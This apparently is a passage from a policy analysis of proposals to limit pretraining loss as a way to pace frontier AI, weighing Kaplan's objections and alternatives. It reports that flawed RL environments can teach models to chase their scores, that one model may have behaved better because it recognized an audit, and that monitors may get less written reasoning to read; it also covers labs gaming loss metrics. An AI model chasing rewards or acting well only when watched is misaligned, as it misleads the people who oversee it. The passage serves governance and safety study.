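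Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers but not for the choice of text, and that choice can change how two labs' models rank. Microsoft's score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set can be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, except that OpenAI's models may have trained on code more like the test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested that wider comparisons might need bits per byte and new test sets.

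Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. Collecting the text does seem easy, but keeping it out of training data is harder, because a lab that holds a copy can train on it. The third party would have to run the models itself or use text written after the models finished training. Labs would also have to agree on how much of the set should be code, and each lab's models would score better on a mixture close to their own training data.

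Letting each lab use its own test set and limiting how far its loss may fall would avoid some of these problems. But a drop of 0.03 can represent very different amounts of progress on two datasets with different lowest achievable losses, and nobody knows what those lowest losses are.

### Kaplan's objections and alternative

In his reply of December 4, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from RL, which let o3 far outperform GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Anthropic's 2026 models show a smaller mismatch between loss and capability. By the figures in 机器之心, a loss limit of 0.240 would have stopped Anthropic's unreleased model of August 2026 but allowed Opus 5.5, which scores 1.6 points higher on the company's capability index.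 This objection rules out a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

The second drawback is that a lab could make its loss look worse without making its product worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives and leaving the test data in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the lab gives up almost nothing by doing this. But to get a low capability score, it would have to ship a weaker product or lie.

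Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a very capable model never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to tokens that do occur, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a milder version might go unnoticed. If a model gives one token in 1,000 a probability of one in 500 million, its average loss rises by about 0.02, equal to nearly a year of OpenAI's progress at its pre-2026 rate. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code or by briefly retraining the model to see whether its loss drops. They would have more trouble if a lab had a real reason to change its training objective.

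Kaplan's third objection is that labs would respond to a limit by doing more RL on smaller base models, or by moving next-token prediction into the RL stage. He considers this more dangerous because a flaw in one of the thousands of environments Anthropic uses for RL can teach a model to chase its score. As evidence, he cites four models that went through later training together, where the larger ones behaved better in Anthropic's automated audits. Their misalignment scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

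Four models from one company are weak support for a general rule, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognized the audit. Kaplan also concedes the risk that monitors will have less to read, since OpenAI has found that models can do more without written reasoning as loss falls. He expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, but a scaling law for loss doesn't guarantee that.

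Larsen and colleagues also warn that labs could keep improving their pretraining methods while a limit holds, then use all the improvements at once when it ends. Someone who stole the methods could use them sooner. If efficiency doubled every six months (a made-up rate), a one-year limit would store up a fourfold gain. They also suspect that existing base models may be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor the proposal because an incomplete limit would slow development and labs could amend it, though they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

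Training-compute thresholds have an even more basic weakness, which is that they don't account for efficiency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that. The company has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. This would cover today's models, but with further gains in efficiency, capable models would fall below the new threshold too.

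Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability indexes measured after training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Kaplan would also track how much AI speeds up research and how much people still take part. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs and test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to allow such evaluators. A lab would also wait some days before using a new frontier model for its own capabilities research.

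This combination would catch both o3 and GPT-4.5. But its capability scores arrive later than a loss measurement, after the lab has done the RL that Kaplan considers the riskier stage. The scores also depend on how many tokens and attempts the evaluators allow, so a limit on an index would have to specify both numbers.
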